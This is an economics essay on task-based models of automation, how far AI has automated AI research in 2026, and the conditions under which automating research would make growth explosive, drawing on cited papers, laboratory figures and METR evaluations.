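It is difficult to add new tasks to a model in which all tasks are necessary. Suppose 100 workers divide their time equally between ten tasks, and ε is 0.5. Adding an eleventh task and dividing their time equally between all eleven reduces output by 17 per cent, because the same workers have one more necessary task to do. If ε were 2, output would rise by 10 per cent. Acemoglu and Restrepo avoid the problem by having each new task replace an old one. Jones and Tonetti avoid it by treating inventions as new ways of doing tasks that have always existed. Farmers,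 for example, have always tilled the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a satellite-guided tractor. In Jones and Tonetti's model, an invention helps labour only by making people better at a task, and the number of tasks people could do never grows.

Nakamura and Zeira conclude the opposite: because firms do take up new tasks, tasks must be substitutes, with ε above one. Labour can still keep a share of income in their model if each further task is harder to automate than the last. If ε is 2, for example, a good's share of spending halves when its price doubles. Suppose the first automated good costs 10 units and receives 10 per cent of spending, and each further good costs twice as much to make by machine. The second good then receives 5 per cent of spending and the third 2.5 per cent, so capital's share approaches 20 per cent but never passes it.

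Firms will use those increasingly expensive machines only if wages keep rising too. In the example, wages must double with each newly automated task, which requires the number of tasks people do to roughly double as well. Labour's share therefore depends on machines becoming more expensive as they move on to harder work. If every good instead cost 10 units to make by machine, capital's share would reach 100 per cent at the tenth task. A general-purpose AI that could take on new kinds of work at little extra cost would be much closer to this second case.

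### If AI can also do the new tasks

In the past, people did each new task until someone designed a machine for it. A power loom could weave, but it couldn't do the work the weavers found next. A general AI system might do a new task as soon as someone describes it.

Suppose the economy always has ten tasks, each earning a tenth of income, and one new task replaces the oldest each year. Every task then lasts ten years. If people do each task for its first six years before machines take over, they do six of the ten tasks, and labour's share is 60 per cent. If AI takes over after one year, labour's share is 10 per cent, and inventing tasks twice as fast would raise it only to 20 per cent. If AI can do every new task from the start, labour's share is zero however many tasks people invent.

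*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, a 2026 simulation, finds that labour's share of income dips as AI spreads, then settles at about 40 per cent if no new tasks appear or about 60 per cent if new tasks fully offset automation. The simulation treats new tasks as equally productive to the automated ones, so they move income from capital to labour and leave output almost unchanged. The range from 40 to 60 per cent comes from how far new tasks are assumed to offset automation, and the simulation gives no independent reason to expect either end.

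Some new tasks might stay with people for a long time, for instance because they need a human body or customers want a person to do them. Governments could also encourage inventions that create work. Trammell and Korinek doubt that such policies could keep both growth and labour's share above zero for ever, because they argue that rising wages eventually make even very expensive machines profitable.

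## What it means to automate AI research and training, and how far it has gone

Task models can describe a single industry as well as a whole economy. The AI industry is a special case because its product can take over some of the work of making the next version. Nordhaus assumed that computers improve at a fixed rate, regardless of who does the work. How much AI could change that rate depends on which research tasks it takes over and how much the remaining tasks limit progress.

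### The tasks in making a model

Researchers at an AI laboratory start with a question, such as whether a different way of filtering training text would produce a better model. They write the code for an experiment, assemble the data and train a small model to see whether the idea works. The best ideas go into the main training run, called pre-training, in which thousands of chips adjust the parameters of the full-size model for weeks or months. Post-training then teaches the model to follow instructions, reason through problems and use software tools. Evaluation tests what the model can do and whether it is safe to release.

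The table shows roughly how people, AI and computation divide this work in 2026. It builds on the stages of research described in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026).

| Task | People | AI | Pure computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing research questions | Set priorities and allocate computing | Suggests and ranks ideas | None |
| Writing code | Specify and check it | Does most of the writing | Runs automatic tests |
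| Gathering and generating data | Decide what to collect or buy | Writes and filters examples | Processes the text |
| Running experiments | Decide which results to trust | Sets up jobs, finds faults, plots results | Trains the small models |
| Supervising the main training run | Decide when to intervene | Helps with monitoring | Adjusts the parameters |
| Post-training | Choose which behaviour to reward | Writes and grades exercises | Adjusts the parameters |
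| Evaluation | Choose the tests and decide on release | Writes tests and analyses answers | Runs the model on the tests |

Automating research means giving AI the work in the "People" column. Supervising the main run, for instance, takes judgement. Chan and colleagues describe rules of thumb and interventions on the fly, and say there is little data on how well AI can help. Machines do all the work in the last column, but this isn't a sign of automated research, because nobody could ever do the arithmetic of a training run by hand.

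*Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, lists more than 60 tasks in six categories so that automation can be measured in more detail. The group rates each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does it from start to finish with little or no human involvement. A rating of 2 means AI speeds up parts of the task, and a 4 means it does most of the task from a general request while a person supervises. The ratings are the group's own judgements. The list could also go out of date, because AI systems working together may not need to do everything human researchers do, such as writing memos that summarise their findings.

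Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a longer list. According to Tadepalli (2026), *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Anthropic divided its research into 378 categories, weighted each by the staff time spent on it and rated how far AI had automated it. Anthropic published only the totals. Weighting by staff time stops trivial tasks from counting as much as large ones, but people spend less time on a task when AI speeds it up, so the most automated tasks count for less.

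### Three measures of automation

The share of tasks automated, the share of costs paid to capital and the speed-up of progress can change independently. Suppose a laboratory works on one project at a time, because each builds on the last. Each project takes 100 hours of staff time, with 80 spent writing code and 20 choosing the question and interpreting the results. It also takes 100 hours of experiments, which cannot overlap with the staff work. Staff cost $20,000 per project and computing costs $60,000. Capital receives 75 per cent of the spending, although AI does none of the research.

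Now AI takes over the coding, does it ten times faster and uses $2,000 of computing. Staff costs fall to $4,000, and capital's share rises to 94 per cent. AI does 80 per cent of what used to be staff work, but the project's duration falls only from 200 hours to 128, so progress is only 1.6 times as fast.

| Change to the laboratory | Staff work automated | Capital's share of cost | Speed of progress |
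|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75% | 1.0 |
| Computing doubles in price | 0% | 86% | 1.0 |
| AI writes the code | 80% | 94% | 1.6 |
| AI also makes the decisions, ten times faster | 100% | 100% | 1.8 |
| AI's decisions also halve the experiments needed | 100% | 100% | 3.3 |

More expensive computing raises capital's share without automating anything. When AI writes the code, people account for only 6 per cent of the cost, but they still decide how to spend the rest, and a badly chosen research question could waste all of it. Once AI does everything, the first two measures can't rise any further, but progress can still become nearly twice as fast if AI chooses experiments better than people did.

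Chan and colleagues similarly argue that AI could do most research tasks in real laboratories while one human activity, such as setting the direction of research, still held back progress. Automating that last activity might speed up progress dramatically while barely changing the statistics.

Even in the last row, progress speeds up only once. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes this kind of initial speed-up from acceleration, in which each advance comes sooner than the one before.

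### What laboratories spend on computing and staff

In most research and development, salaries cost far more than equipment. *Economic Impacts of AI-Augmented R&D* (Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson, 2024) estimates capital's share of R&D costs in general at about 0.1. If research organisations minimise their costs, an input's share of cost equals its output elasticity, so 10 per cent more equipment would raise research output by about 1 per cent.

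AI laboratories use far more capital. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 estimate by Ben Cottier and colleagues that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If nearly all the rest was spent on computing, capital's share was close to two-thirds, and 10 per cent more computing would raise research output by more than 6 per cent. The comparison with 0.1 is rough, because the estimate covers the cost of training models rather than a laboratory's whole research budget.

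Laboratories use most of their computing for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate by Josh You of Epoch AI that in 2024 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, used only 10 per cent of its R&D computing for the final training runs of its models. The rest went on experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model. Other researchers have found similar proportions at Chinese companies. Combining the 10 per cent figure with the salary estimate gives a budget of roughly 33 per cent for staff, 60 per cent for experiments and 7 per cent for final training runs. On these figures, laboratories already had a high capital share in 2024, before AI did much of the research.

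The most informative figure would be spending on inference for research, which is the cost of running AI models that write code and carry out experiments. This part of the computing bill directly replaces staff work. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on it. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months, but it gave no starting point, so the share could have risen from 0.01 to 1 per cent or from 0.5 to 50 per cent.

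Chan and colleagues propose that laboratories publish computing costs as a percentage of all R&D spending, but give no values. They would combine this with a breakdown of how laboratories use their computing, since bigger training runs, more expensive chips or waste could also raise the percentage. They also mention a broader measure that would count human work throughout a laboratory's supply chain. A laboratory with no researchers would still depend on the people who design and make its chips.

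AI laboratories have so far increased their staff as well as their computing power. According to estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collected, total staff at the leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, while the world's stock of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold a year.

### How well computing replaces researchers

Researchers can save computing by designing experiments carefully, and a laboratory with plenty of computing can try many ideas without thinking hard about each. The effect of automating research depends partly on how easily thought can replace experiments. If AI supplied a million extra researchers but no extra chips, they could achieve a lot if the replacement is easy, but very little if every idea needs a large test.

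Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between research computing and researchers. They used 27 annual observations of four laboratories: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google's DeepMind and the Chinese company DeepSeek. The data run from 2014 to 2024, before AI could do much research itself. In their first model, a laboratory that minimises its costs chooses

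ln(research computing / staff) = σ × ln(wage / price of computing) + constant

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which would make computing and staff strong substitutes. At that value, when the relative price of computing falls by 1 per cent, laboratories use about 2.6 per cent more computing per employee and spend about 1.6 per cent more on computing relative to staff.

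Their second model measures computing by how many experiments it can support at close to the size of the largest models. If the price of computing halves while the largest models take ten times as much computing to train, a fixed budget buys twice as much computing but only a fifth as many of these experiments. With this change, the estimate falls to −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

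Whitfill and Wu see arguments for both models. Adding the size of training runs to the equation completely changed the estimate, which should not have happened if the first model were right. But the second model depends more heavily on their weakest data. They had no yearly figures for research computing, so they relied on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024 and assumed that every laboratory always used a third as much computing for research as for training. This amounts to assuming that the number of full-size experiments a laboratory could run never changed.

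The assumed ratio of one to three also conflicts with You's estimate for the same company and year, which is nine to one in favour of experiments. The two sources may draw the line between research and training differently. A wrong ratio would not affect either estimate of σ if the ratio stayed constant, but it could distort both if the ratio changed over time. The staff figures also include people who do no research, and Whitfill and Wu had to infer many of the wages from sources such as job advertisements.

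*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, whose authors include Whitfill and Wu, calls these findings inconclusive. It proposes that laboratories give teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and computing, or at least ask managers how much more they would achieve with twice the staff, twice the computing, or both. Ho and Whitfill also argue that experiments are the best way to improve the evidence.

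Tadepalli's elasticity of substitution between research tasks, 0.61, is an assumption borrowed from a model of the wider economy. The model also leaves out the computing power that experiments use, so it cannot show whether a shortage of experiments would slow automated researchers.

### Tests of AI doing research

*Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) reports that AI researchers predicted engineering would be easier to automate than coming up with ideas. The evidence from 2026 largely supports their prediction.

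METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, measures models by their time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. According to METR figures that Tadepalli cites, the time horizon of the best models on software and research tasks doubled every 196 days between 2019 and 2025, or every 131 days if counted only from 2023. Cunningham and colleagues report results of laboratories' own tests from the technical documents published with new models. The models generally beat people who had between 8 and 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, but they solved few complex debugging problems.

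Tadepalli estimates how much research AI can do from its time horizon, assuming that it can do every task shorter than the horizon and none that are longer. From the lengths of 96 METR tasks, Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the work still left to people, though the figure ranges from 30 to 73 per cent depending on the inputs. With horizons doubling every 131 days, people would have 8 per cent of the research work they do now left after a year.

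Laboratories were doubling or tripling their staff each year during much of this period. That doesn't refute the estimate, because researchers can become more valuable while they still limit the pace of progress. The length of a task is only one of the things that make research hard, and METR's tasks are tidier than most work in a laboratory. Deciding which of five projects to drop may take a person only an hour, but it could be harder to automate than a week of coding.

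The evidence on AI's research ideas is less clear. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Si, Yang and Hashimoto in which AI ideas earned high ratings relative to human ones. They also cite Trehan and Chopra's *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026), which describes four attempts at autonomous research and reports weaknesses in execution and in taste, meaning judgement about what is worth trying.

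In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents two research questions from unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering and wrote papers, but the original researchers graded the papers and rejected both. *Evaluations and Measurement* (MINT Research, 2026) notes that the study's co-authors recorded their predictions before the runs, which makes a surprising result harder to explain away. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a related essay from AI as Normal Technology, argues that most other tests cover only narrow tasks with easily checked answers. However, the study covered only two cases, and researchers may be hard on a paper that approaches their own question differently. Laboratories have since released stronger models.

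The improvements AI finds on its own fit the same pattern. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) discusses a project in which the researcher Andrej Karpathy let agents repeatedly adjust the training of a small model. The agents found real improvements, mostly by tuning existing settings. One change was to the random seed, the number that starts a program's random choices, and any gain from changing it is probably luck. Karpathy found the agents hesitant with open-ended ideas.

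### How much faster research has become

The laboratories' own figures are higher for work closer to coding. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, reported in *Automating AI Research* in May that the vast majority of people he meets at leading laboratories and around Silicon Valley now code entirely through AI systems. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, according to figures from the company's *When AI builds itself* cited by Cunningham and colleagues.

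Lines of code are a poor measure of progress. In October 2025 Redwood Research, an AI safety group, published a guess that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90 per cent of the code, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very little value.

Technical staff at Anthropic estimated that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, made them about four times as productive. In a broader METR survey, technical workers put their gains at between 1.4 and 2 times. People are bad at judging their own productivity gains, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high. They point to a 2025 METR study in which AI tools reduced experienced programmers' productivity.

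Even if staff really became four times as productive, research would speed up by less than a factor of four. If staff are a third of the cost of research and σ is one, research effort rises by a factor of 4^(1/3), or about 1.6, but it doesn't rise at all if extra work achieves nothing without extra experiments.

Cunningham and colleagues spread the fourfold gain over the 16 points by which models had improved on an index of AI capabilities since early 2025, which gives about 9 per cent per point. They calculate that a self-sustaining acceleration would require 15 per cent. They consider the 9 per cent generous because the survey answers are probably too high, and accounting for staff being only a third of the cost would reduce it to about 3 per cent. But they expect the gain per point to keep growing as models improve.

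AI has also begun to make some research decisions. In Anthropic's comparison of research decisions, Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64 per cent of the time, up from 50 per cent for the company's 2025 models. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports Anthropic's claim that people now make less than 10 per cent of decisions about direction. It also reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol post-trained a smaller model, Luna, from a fairly vague instruction. A count of decisions does not measure how important the remaining human ones are, since choosing the design of the next model may matter more than many choices about how to test it.

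The best evidence on overall progress comes from an outside evaluator, METR, which interviewed Anthropic's staff and examined the company's internal data and the scores of unreleased models between August and October 2026. According to a summary by Globaia, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the evaluators would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times as fast. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the speed-up, which implies that AI alone would have raised the pace to roughly 1.8 times the earlier rate.

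A doubling is much less than the eightfold rise in code, and close to what the example laboratory gained from automating its coding. METR found that the speed-up came mainly from AI helping researchers. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training entirely on its own, although researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life". Anthropic writes that AI cannot yet design and build its own successor unaided. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI acknowledged in September that it does not yet know how to reach full automation safely.

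## When automated research would make growth explosive

METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before may describe only a one-off speed-up. Whether growth becomes explosive depends on how much research AI can do as it improves, and on how quickly good ideas become harder to find.

### One equation for self-improvement

Suppose a technology of quality S improves itself at the rate

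dS/dt = S^(1−β)

Dividing by S gives the growth rate, S^(−β). If β is above zero, growth slows as the technology improves. If β is zero, growth is exponential, at a constant rate. If β is below zero, growth speeds up and S reaches infinity in finite time. The table shows the three outcomes for a technology that starts at 1 and initially grows at 10 per cent a year.

| β | Level after 10 years | Level after 19 years | Growth rate in year 19 |
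|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 5% |
| 0 | 2.7 | 6.7 | 10% |
| −0.5 | 4.0 | 400 | 200% |

With β at −0.5, S becomes infinite in year 20. Yet after ten years the highest path is less than twice the lowest, so it would be hard to tell from early data on the level of the technology which path it was on.

To see what determines β, bring in research effort, R:

dS/dt = R^λ × S^(1−γ)

Here γ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort speeds up progress, and is usually below one because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. If research effort grows at a steady rate, the technology eventually grows λ/γ times as fast. Economists call this ratio the returns to research, which is the percentage gain in a technology from a lasting 1 per cent rise in research input. With returns of 0.5, a technology can grow at 2 per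 cent a year only if research effort grows at 4 per cent a year.

Now suppose that AI running on a fixed number of chips does all the research, and let S be the efficiency of its software. Doubling S doubles the number of AI researchers that the chips can run, so R rises in proportion to S. The equation becomes dS/dt = S^(1+λ−γ), so β = γ − λ. Growth is explosive if λ is larger than γ, that is, if the returns to research are above one. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that this describes an explosion in the quantity of AI labour rather than in its intelligence. He treats it as something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on making itself cleverer.

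### Why ideas get harder to find

The best-known measurements of γ come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. They found that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. Over that period chip density grew by about 35 per cent a year and research effort by about 7 per cent, so the returns to chip research were about 5. Returns are much lower in most fields, and about a third for the economy as a whole. Cunningham and colleagues conclude from this work that steady progress in industries from agriculture to semiconductors requires ever more research effort.

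Whether AI researchers would face the same decline depends on its cause. Aghion and colleagues consider two explanations. One is that each generation has more to learn before it can contribute anything new. AI might escape that limit, because it could absorb far more existing knowledge than any person. The other is that people find the easiest ideas first. In that case AI would face the same decline, because being better at research would not create more ideas to find.

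### Machines that produce ideas

In the research half of their work, Aghion and colleagues apply the task model to the production of ideas. Research consists of tasks such as running experiments and analysing data, and machines can take these over just as they take over tasks in a factory. Suppose machines do all the research while people still produce all the goods. Then

dA/dt = K × A^(1−γ)

dK/dt = s × A × L − δK

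where A is the stock of ideas, K the stock of machines, L the number of workers, s the saving rate and δ the rate at which machines wear out. Output buys machines, machines produce ideas, and ideas raise output. When people do the research the loop is broken, because a richer economy can buy more machines but cannot buy a larger population.

If the stock of ideas, A, and the stock of machines, K, both double, output and investment also double, so the stock of machines keeps growing at the same rate. The growth rate of ideas, K/A^γ, changes by a factor of 2^(1−γ). It rises by 41 per cent if γ is 0.5 and halves if γ is 2. Growth is therefore explosive if γ is below one, even though machines produce no goods.

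When people still do some research tasks, the outcome depends on ε, the elasticity of substitution between research tasks. If ε is above one, growth is explosive under fairly general conditions, even without any further automation, because research can continue without people. Aghion and colleagues therefore consider this case less natural to study.

If ε equals one, explosive growth requires only that machines do enough of the tasks. When output is proportional to the stock of ideas, the condition is

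fraction of research tasks that machines do / (fraction of production tasks that people do × γ) > 1

If machines do half the tasks in both research and production and γ is 0.5, the left side is 2 and growth is explosive. If γ is 3, close to the estimate for the whole economy, the left side is only a third and growth is not explosive. With γ at 3, even if research were fully automated, machines would also have to do more than two-thirds of production for growth to be explosive. The economist Philip Trammell found a wrong step in the published proof of the condition for explosive growth and supplied a correct proof. The AI model ChatGPT 5.2 Pro later produced another.

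If ε is below one, growth explodes only if machines take over every research task. A single burst of automation raises the level of technology but not its long-run growth rate, because the remaining human tasks soon limit research. Steady automation raises the growth rate but doesn't make growth accelerate. When producers automate a constant fraction θ of the remaining research tasks each year, a fixed number of researchers can concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks, and ideas grow at θ/[(1 − ε) × γ]. With θ at 1 per cent, ε at 0.5 and γ at one, that is 2 per cent a year.

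### A condition for the whole economy

AI depends on two kinds of research, on software and on chips, which progress at very different rates. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, built a model in which several research sectors help each other and the wider economy pays for them. A simplified derivation of their condition starts with the size of the AI workforce:

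AI workers = software efficiency × computing power per dollar × dollars invested in chips

In the long run investment grows as fast as output, so

growth of AI workers = growth of software + growth of hardware + growth of output

The number of people is constant, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one. If AI does a fraction f of the work in a sector, then 1 per cent more AI workers raises the sector's total labour by f per cent. Multiplying by the returns to research, r, gives the gain in each technology:

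growth of software = r(software) × f(software) × growth of AI workers

The same equation holds for hardware and for general research, which covers every other technology. Output grows for two reasons. AI workers produce goods directly, and general research makes all production more efficient. Higher output also pays for more buildings and ordinary machines, which magnifies the gain from general research by a factor of one divided by labour's share of income:

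growth of output = f(production) × growth of AI workers + growth of general technology / labour share

Substituting these equations into the one for AI workers shows how much a 1 per cent rise in the AI workforce adds to the AI workforce in the next round. Growth is explosive if the addition is more than 1 per cent:

r(software) × f(software) + r(hardware) × f(hardware) + r(general) × f(general) / labour share + f(production) > 1

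If the left side is 0.5, a rise of 1 per cent leads to a further 0.5 per cent, then 0.25 per cent, and so on to a total of 2 per cent. At 0.75 the total is 4 per cent. At 1 or above, each further rise is at least as large as the one before. This is why the effects of automation increase so steeply near the threshold.

### How much automation the condition requires

To put numbers on the condition, Davidson and colleagues took returns to research from Bloom's team and from a 2024 study of language models by Anson Ho and colleagues. With those values, growth is explosive if

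1 × software + 5 × hardware + 0.53 × general research + 1 × production > 1

where each term is the fraction of that sector's tasks that AI does. The 5 is the return to chip research. The 0.53 is what a general return of about 0.32 gives when divided by a labour share of 60 per cent. The table applies the formula to several cases and adds the dates from the simulations.

| Tasks that AI does | Sum | Outcome |
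|---|---|---|
| 13.3% in every sector | 1.00 | Threshold |
| 20% in hardware research only | 1.00 | Threshold |
| 100% in software research only | 1.00 | Threshold |
| 15% in every sector | 1.13 | Singularity in 16 years |
| 20% in every sector | 1.51 | Singularity in 9 years |
| 100% in software research, 5% elsewhere | 1.33 | Singularity in about 6 years |

The sum determines whether growth explodes but not how soon. Full automation of software research gives a lower sum than 20 per cent automation everywhere but brings the singularity sooner, probably because software already improves much faster than the rest of the economy. When the sum is close to the threshold, an explosion could take many decades.

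In a column about their results, *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues report that automating 8 per cent of tasks, well over half the 13 per cent threshold for explosive growth, would double long-run growth. The column also says that automating a task in hardware research matters about ten times as much as automating one in production. But the coefficients in the paper imply five times, and only five fits the 13 per cent threshold that both publications give.

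The threshold of 13 per cent applies to every sector at once, including chip design and the production of ordinary goods and services, and each task counts in proportion to its cost. AI could therefore write nearly all the code at a few laboratories and remain far below the threshold. When growth became explosive, people would still be doing most of the economy's work and earning most of the pay for it.

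### Uncertain returns and implausible investment

The coefficient on software is the hardest to measure. It is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input. Ho's team found that the computing needed to train a language model of given quality fell by about two-thirds a year, so efficiency roughly tripled each year. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that research input also grew about threefold a year, which gives a coefficient of one and puts software research right on the threshold.

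Other methods give different answers. The table uses estimates collected by Tadepalli to recalculate the six-year scenario, in which AI does all software research and 5 per cent of everything else.

| Field | Returns to software research | Range | Sum, central estimate | Sum, low end of range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 1.16 | 0.86 |
| Computer vision, first estimate | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 1.53 | 0.73 |
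| Computer vision, second estimate | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 1.59 | 1.06 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 2.22 | 1.40 |

Growth is explosive at all four central estimates, but not at the low end of the range for chess or for the first vision estimate. Without the 5 per cent automation elsewhere, growth would not be explosive at the central estimate for chess either.

These estimates all come from periods when researchers' computing power was growing. A 2025 study by Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithms have improved much faster for large training runs than for small ones. Pre-training efficiency rose about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale and only 1.5-fold at small scale. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which the available computing power caps the gains from better algorithms. In that case, progress would stop if the supply of chips stopped growing,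 however many AI researchers were at work. They also offer a more hopeful explanation, which is that researchers may have looked for algorithms that suit large runs because they expected runs to keep growing. If so, automated researchers with a fixed supply of chips could look for different algorithms.

The simulated path also involves implausible investment rates. A country's capital is worth roughly three years of its output, so doubling the stock within a year at constant prices would take three times the country's annual output. The stock of chips is a small part of capital and can grow much faster for a time, as it has in recent years. But Cunningham and colleagues note that outside investors, rather than customers, have paid for most of the laboratories' spending. Basil Halperin, one of the economists behind the explosion condition, is preparing a paper on the possibility of "running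 out of GDP", in which productivity grows too slowly to pay for continued investment in AI research.

Better hardware would ease the problem, because each dollar would buy more computing. That depends on whether AI can automate chip research, which has the largest coefficient in the formula but also needs laboratories, factories and long physical tests. The returns of 5 come from half a century when chips had plenty of room to improve, and returns may be lower as manufacturers approach physical limits.

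### When people keep some of the tasks

The formula sets the elasticity of substitution at one, so unlimited AI labour in some tasks can make up for a shortage of human labour in others. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out bottlenecks, which they consider an important feature of the economics of AI. In Jones and Tonetti's weak-link model, the elasticity is below one, so as AI labour becomes plentiful, adding more of it yields less and the growth it causes trails off. Davidson and colleagues call this effect "endogenous dampening".

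The table shows the effect of adding AI researchers if AI does 90 per cent of research tasks, people do the other 10 per cent, and ε is 0.5. Each AI researcher counts as equal to one person at the tasks it can do.

| AI researchers per human researcher | Research output, relative to people alone | Gain from 1% more AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10 | 0.90% |
| 81 | 50 | 0.50% |
| 810 | 91 | 0.09% |
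| 8,100 | 99 | 0.01% |

Research output can never exceed 100 times its original level. With returns to research of 1.89, the central estimate for language models, a 1 per cent rise in AI researchers can at first lead to a further rise of 1.7 per cent. By the second row the further rise is only 0.95 per cent, too small to sustain explosive growth. Research is by then 50 times as productive, so a bottleneck that prevents a singularity could still allow a very large one-off gain.

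Besides people, tasks that are hard to improve could be a bottleneck. Aghion and colleagues observe that computers have become about a hundred billion times faster since the Second World War, while power stations have made only modest gains and are limited by thermodynamics. If a superintelligent AI made productivity infinite in half of all tasks but could not improve the others, output would rise at most fourfold with ε at 0.5, even after every worker had moved to the unimproved half.

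They also describe how rapid innovation could remove the incentive to innovate. Suppose machines do the first step of each invention and people have to complete the second. If new inventions follow almost immediately, each one makes the previous one obsolete before its inventors can profit from it. Nobody then has a reason to pay for the human step, so innovation slows. This argument assumes that people remain necessary and that their work is funded only by the prospect of private profit.

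### Whether automation can outrun the bottleneck

The table assumes a fixed list of automated tasks. Davidson and colleagues reply that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. The required speed is calculated in the same way as the condition for constant income shares in a task model. The gain from extra AI researchers falls unless the ratio of automated to human tasks grows at least (1 − ε) times as fast as the number of AI researchers per person. If ε is 0.5, the ratio must double each time the AI workforce quadruples. Once AI does nearly everything, doubling the ratio means halving the tasks left to people.

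Explosive growth therefore requires the pace of automation to keep increasing. In an explosion, the AI workforce grows at an accelerating rate, so the tasks left to people must disappear at an accelerating rate too. This could happen if the progress that multiplies AI workers also lets them do new tasks. But the last few tasks may be the hardest to automate, as choosing research directions appears to be today.

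Tadepalli tests whether recent progress has been fast enough for an explosion, using a model of AI research in which the numbers of chips and people are fixed. An explosion requires AI both to need less computing power for a given level of performance and to take over more tasks. Efficiency gains alone aren't enough because the tasks still done by people limit research, as in the table. Nor is it enough for AI only to take over more tasks, because that spreads the same AI labour more thinly. If a laboratory has 100 people and chips that can do the work of 900 more, its output can't exceed that of 1,000 researchers, however many tasks AI learns.

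Growth becomes explosive only if the returns to research exceed one for both efficiency and capability. Tadepalli estimates returns of 1.07 for efficiency, since the cost of running AI at fixed performance fell about 2.5-fold a year while laboratory staff grew about 2.4-fold. The estimate for capability is 3.45, which means that each doubling of research raises the ceiling set by human tasks about 11-fold, far more than the doubling required for an explosion. On these figures, AI is taking over tasks fast enough that the remaining human tasks would not prevent an explosion, and the cost of running AI is the more likely obstacle.

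The margins of error are wide. When Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges 200,000 times, efficiency returns exceeded one in 56 per cent of draws, capability returns in 85 per cent and both in 49 per cent. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49 per cent as the probability of an explosion, because the ranges only span the published evidence. The biggest unknown is how fast AI is becoming more efficient, with estimates running from 9 per cent a year to more than threefold. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth, but in 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest.

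Two of the model's simplifications push its results in opposite directions. It attributes past progress to growth in staff, but laboratories were also buying far more computing, so the returns to labour alone may be lower. It treats AI that is better than any person at choosing research directions as merely a cheaper worker, which may understate what such a system could achieve.

### Computing for experiments

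Software research needs experiments, which Tadepalli's model leaves out. This need weakens the software loop considerably, even if extra researchers can partly replace experiments. If staff account for a third of research costs and the elasticity of substitution between researchers and experiments is one, then 1 per cent more researchers raises research effort by only a third of a per cent. With a fixed supply of computing for experiments, fully automated software research would need returns above three to sustain an explosion, which is higher than any central estimate in the table of returns.

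More efficient software could also reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so a fixed supply of chips might support more experiments. This would help if small experiments remained informative, but not if researchers had to test every idea at the size of the largest models. Investment and better chips could also increase the available computing power, though more slowly than software can improve.

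### Acceleration that stops early

Cunningham and colleagues measure the software loop differently, by multiplying the returns to research, the rise in research effort from a one-point gain on an index of AI capabilities, and the number of points that better algorithms add. They put the returns at one and estimate that a 2.7-fold improvement in algorithms adds about 6.5 points. For the product to exceed one, each point must therefore raise research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent. Their generous estimate of the rise is 9 per cent.

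The threshold depends heavily on the returns. If they are 1.89 instead of 1, the threshold drops to about 8 per cent. The estimate of 9 per cent would exceed it, but the more realistic figure of about 3 per cent would still fall well short.

Even after the threshold is passed, the acceleration might not last. Suppose training has two necessary steps that cost the same, and AI learns to improve only one of them. Making that step 100 times cheaper roughly halves the total cost, and making it a million times cheaper hardly reduces the total further. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of temporary acceleration a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most with work that is easy to check, such as making code run faster, and least with work where testing an idea is expensive, such as designing new kinds of model. Some gains also have a low limit. For example, a program that already uses half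 of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed.

An acceleration could also stay within AI research. Models might become extremely good at improving algorithms, and at related mathematics and programming, but improve much less at the messier tasks that make up most of the economy. In the formula for the whole economy, software research would then be fully automated while the other three terms stayed close to zero, so the outcome would depend almost entirely on the disputed returns to software.

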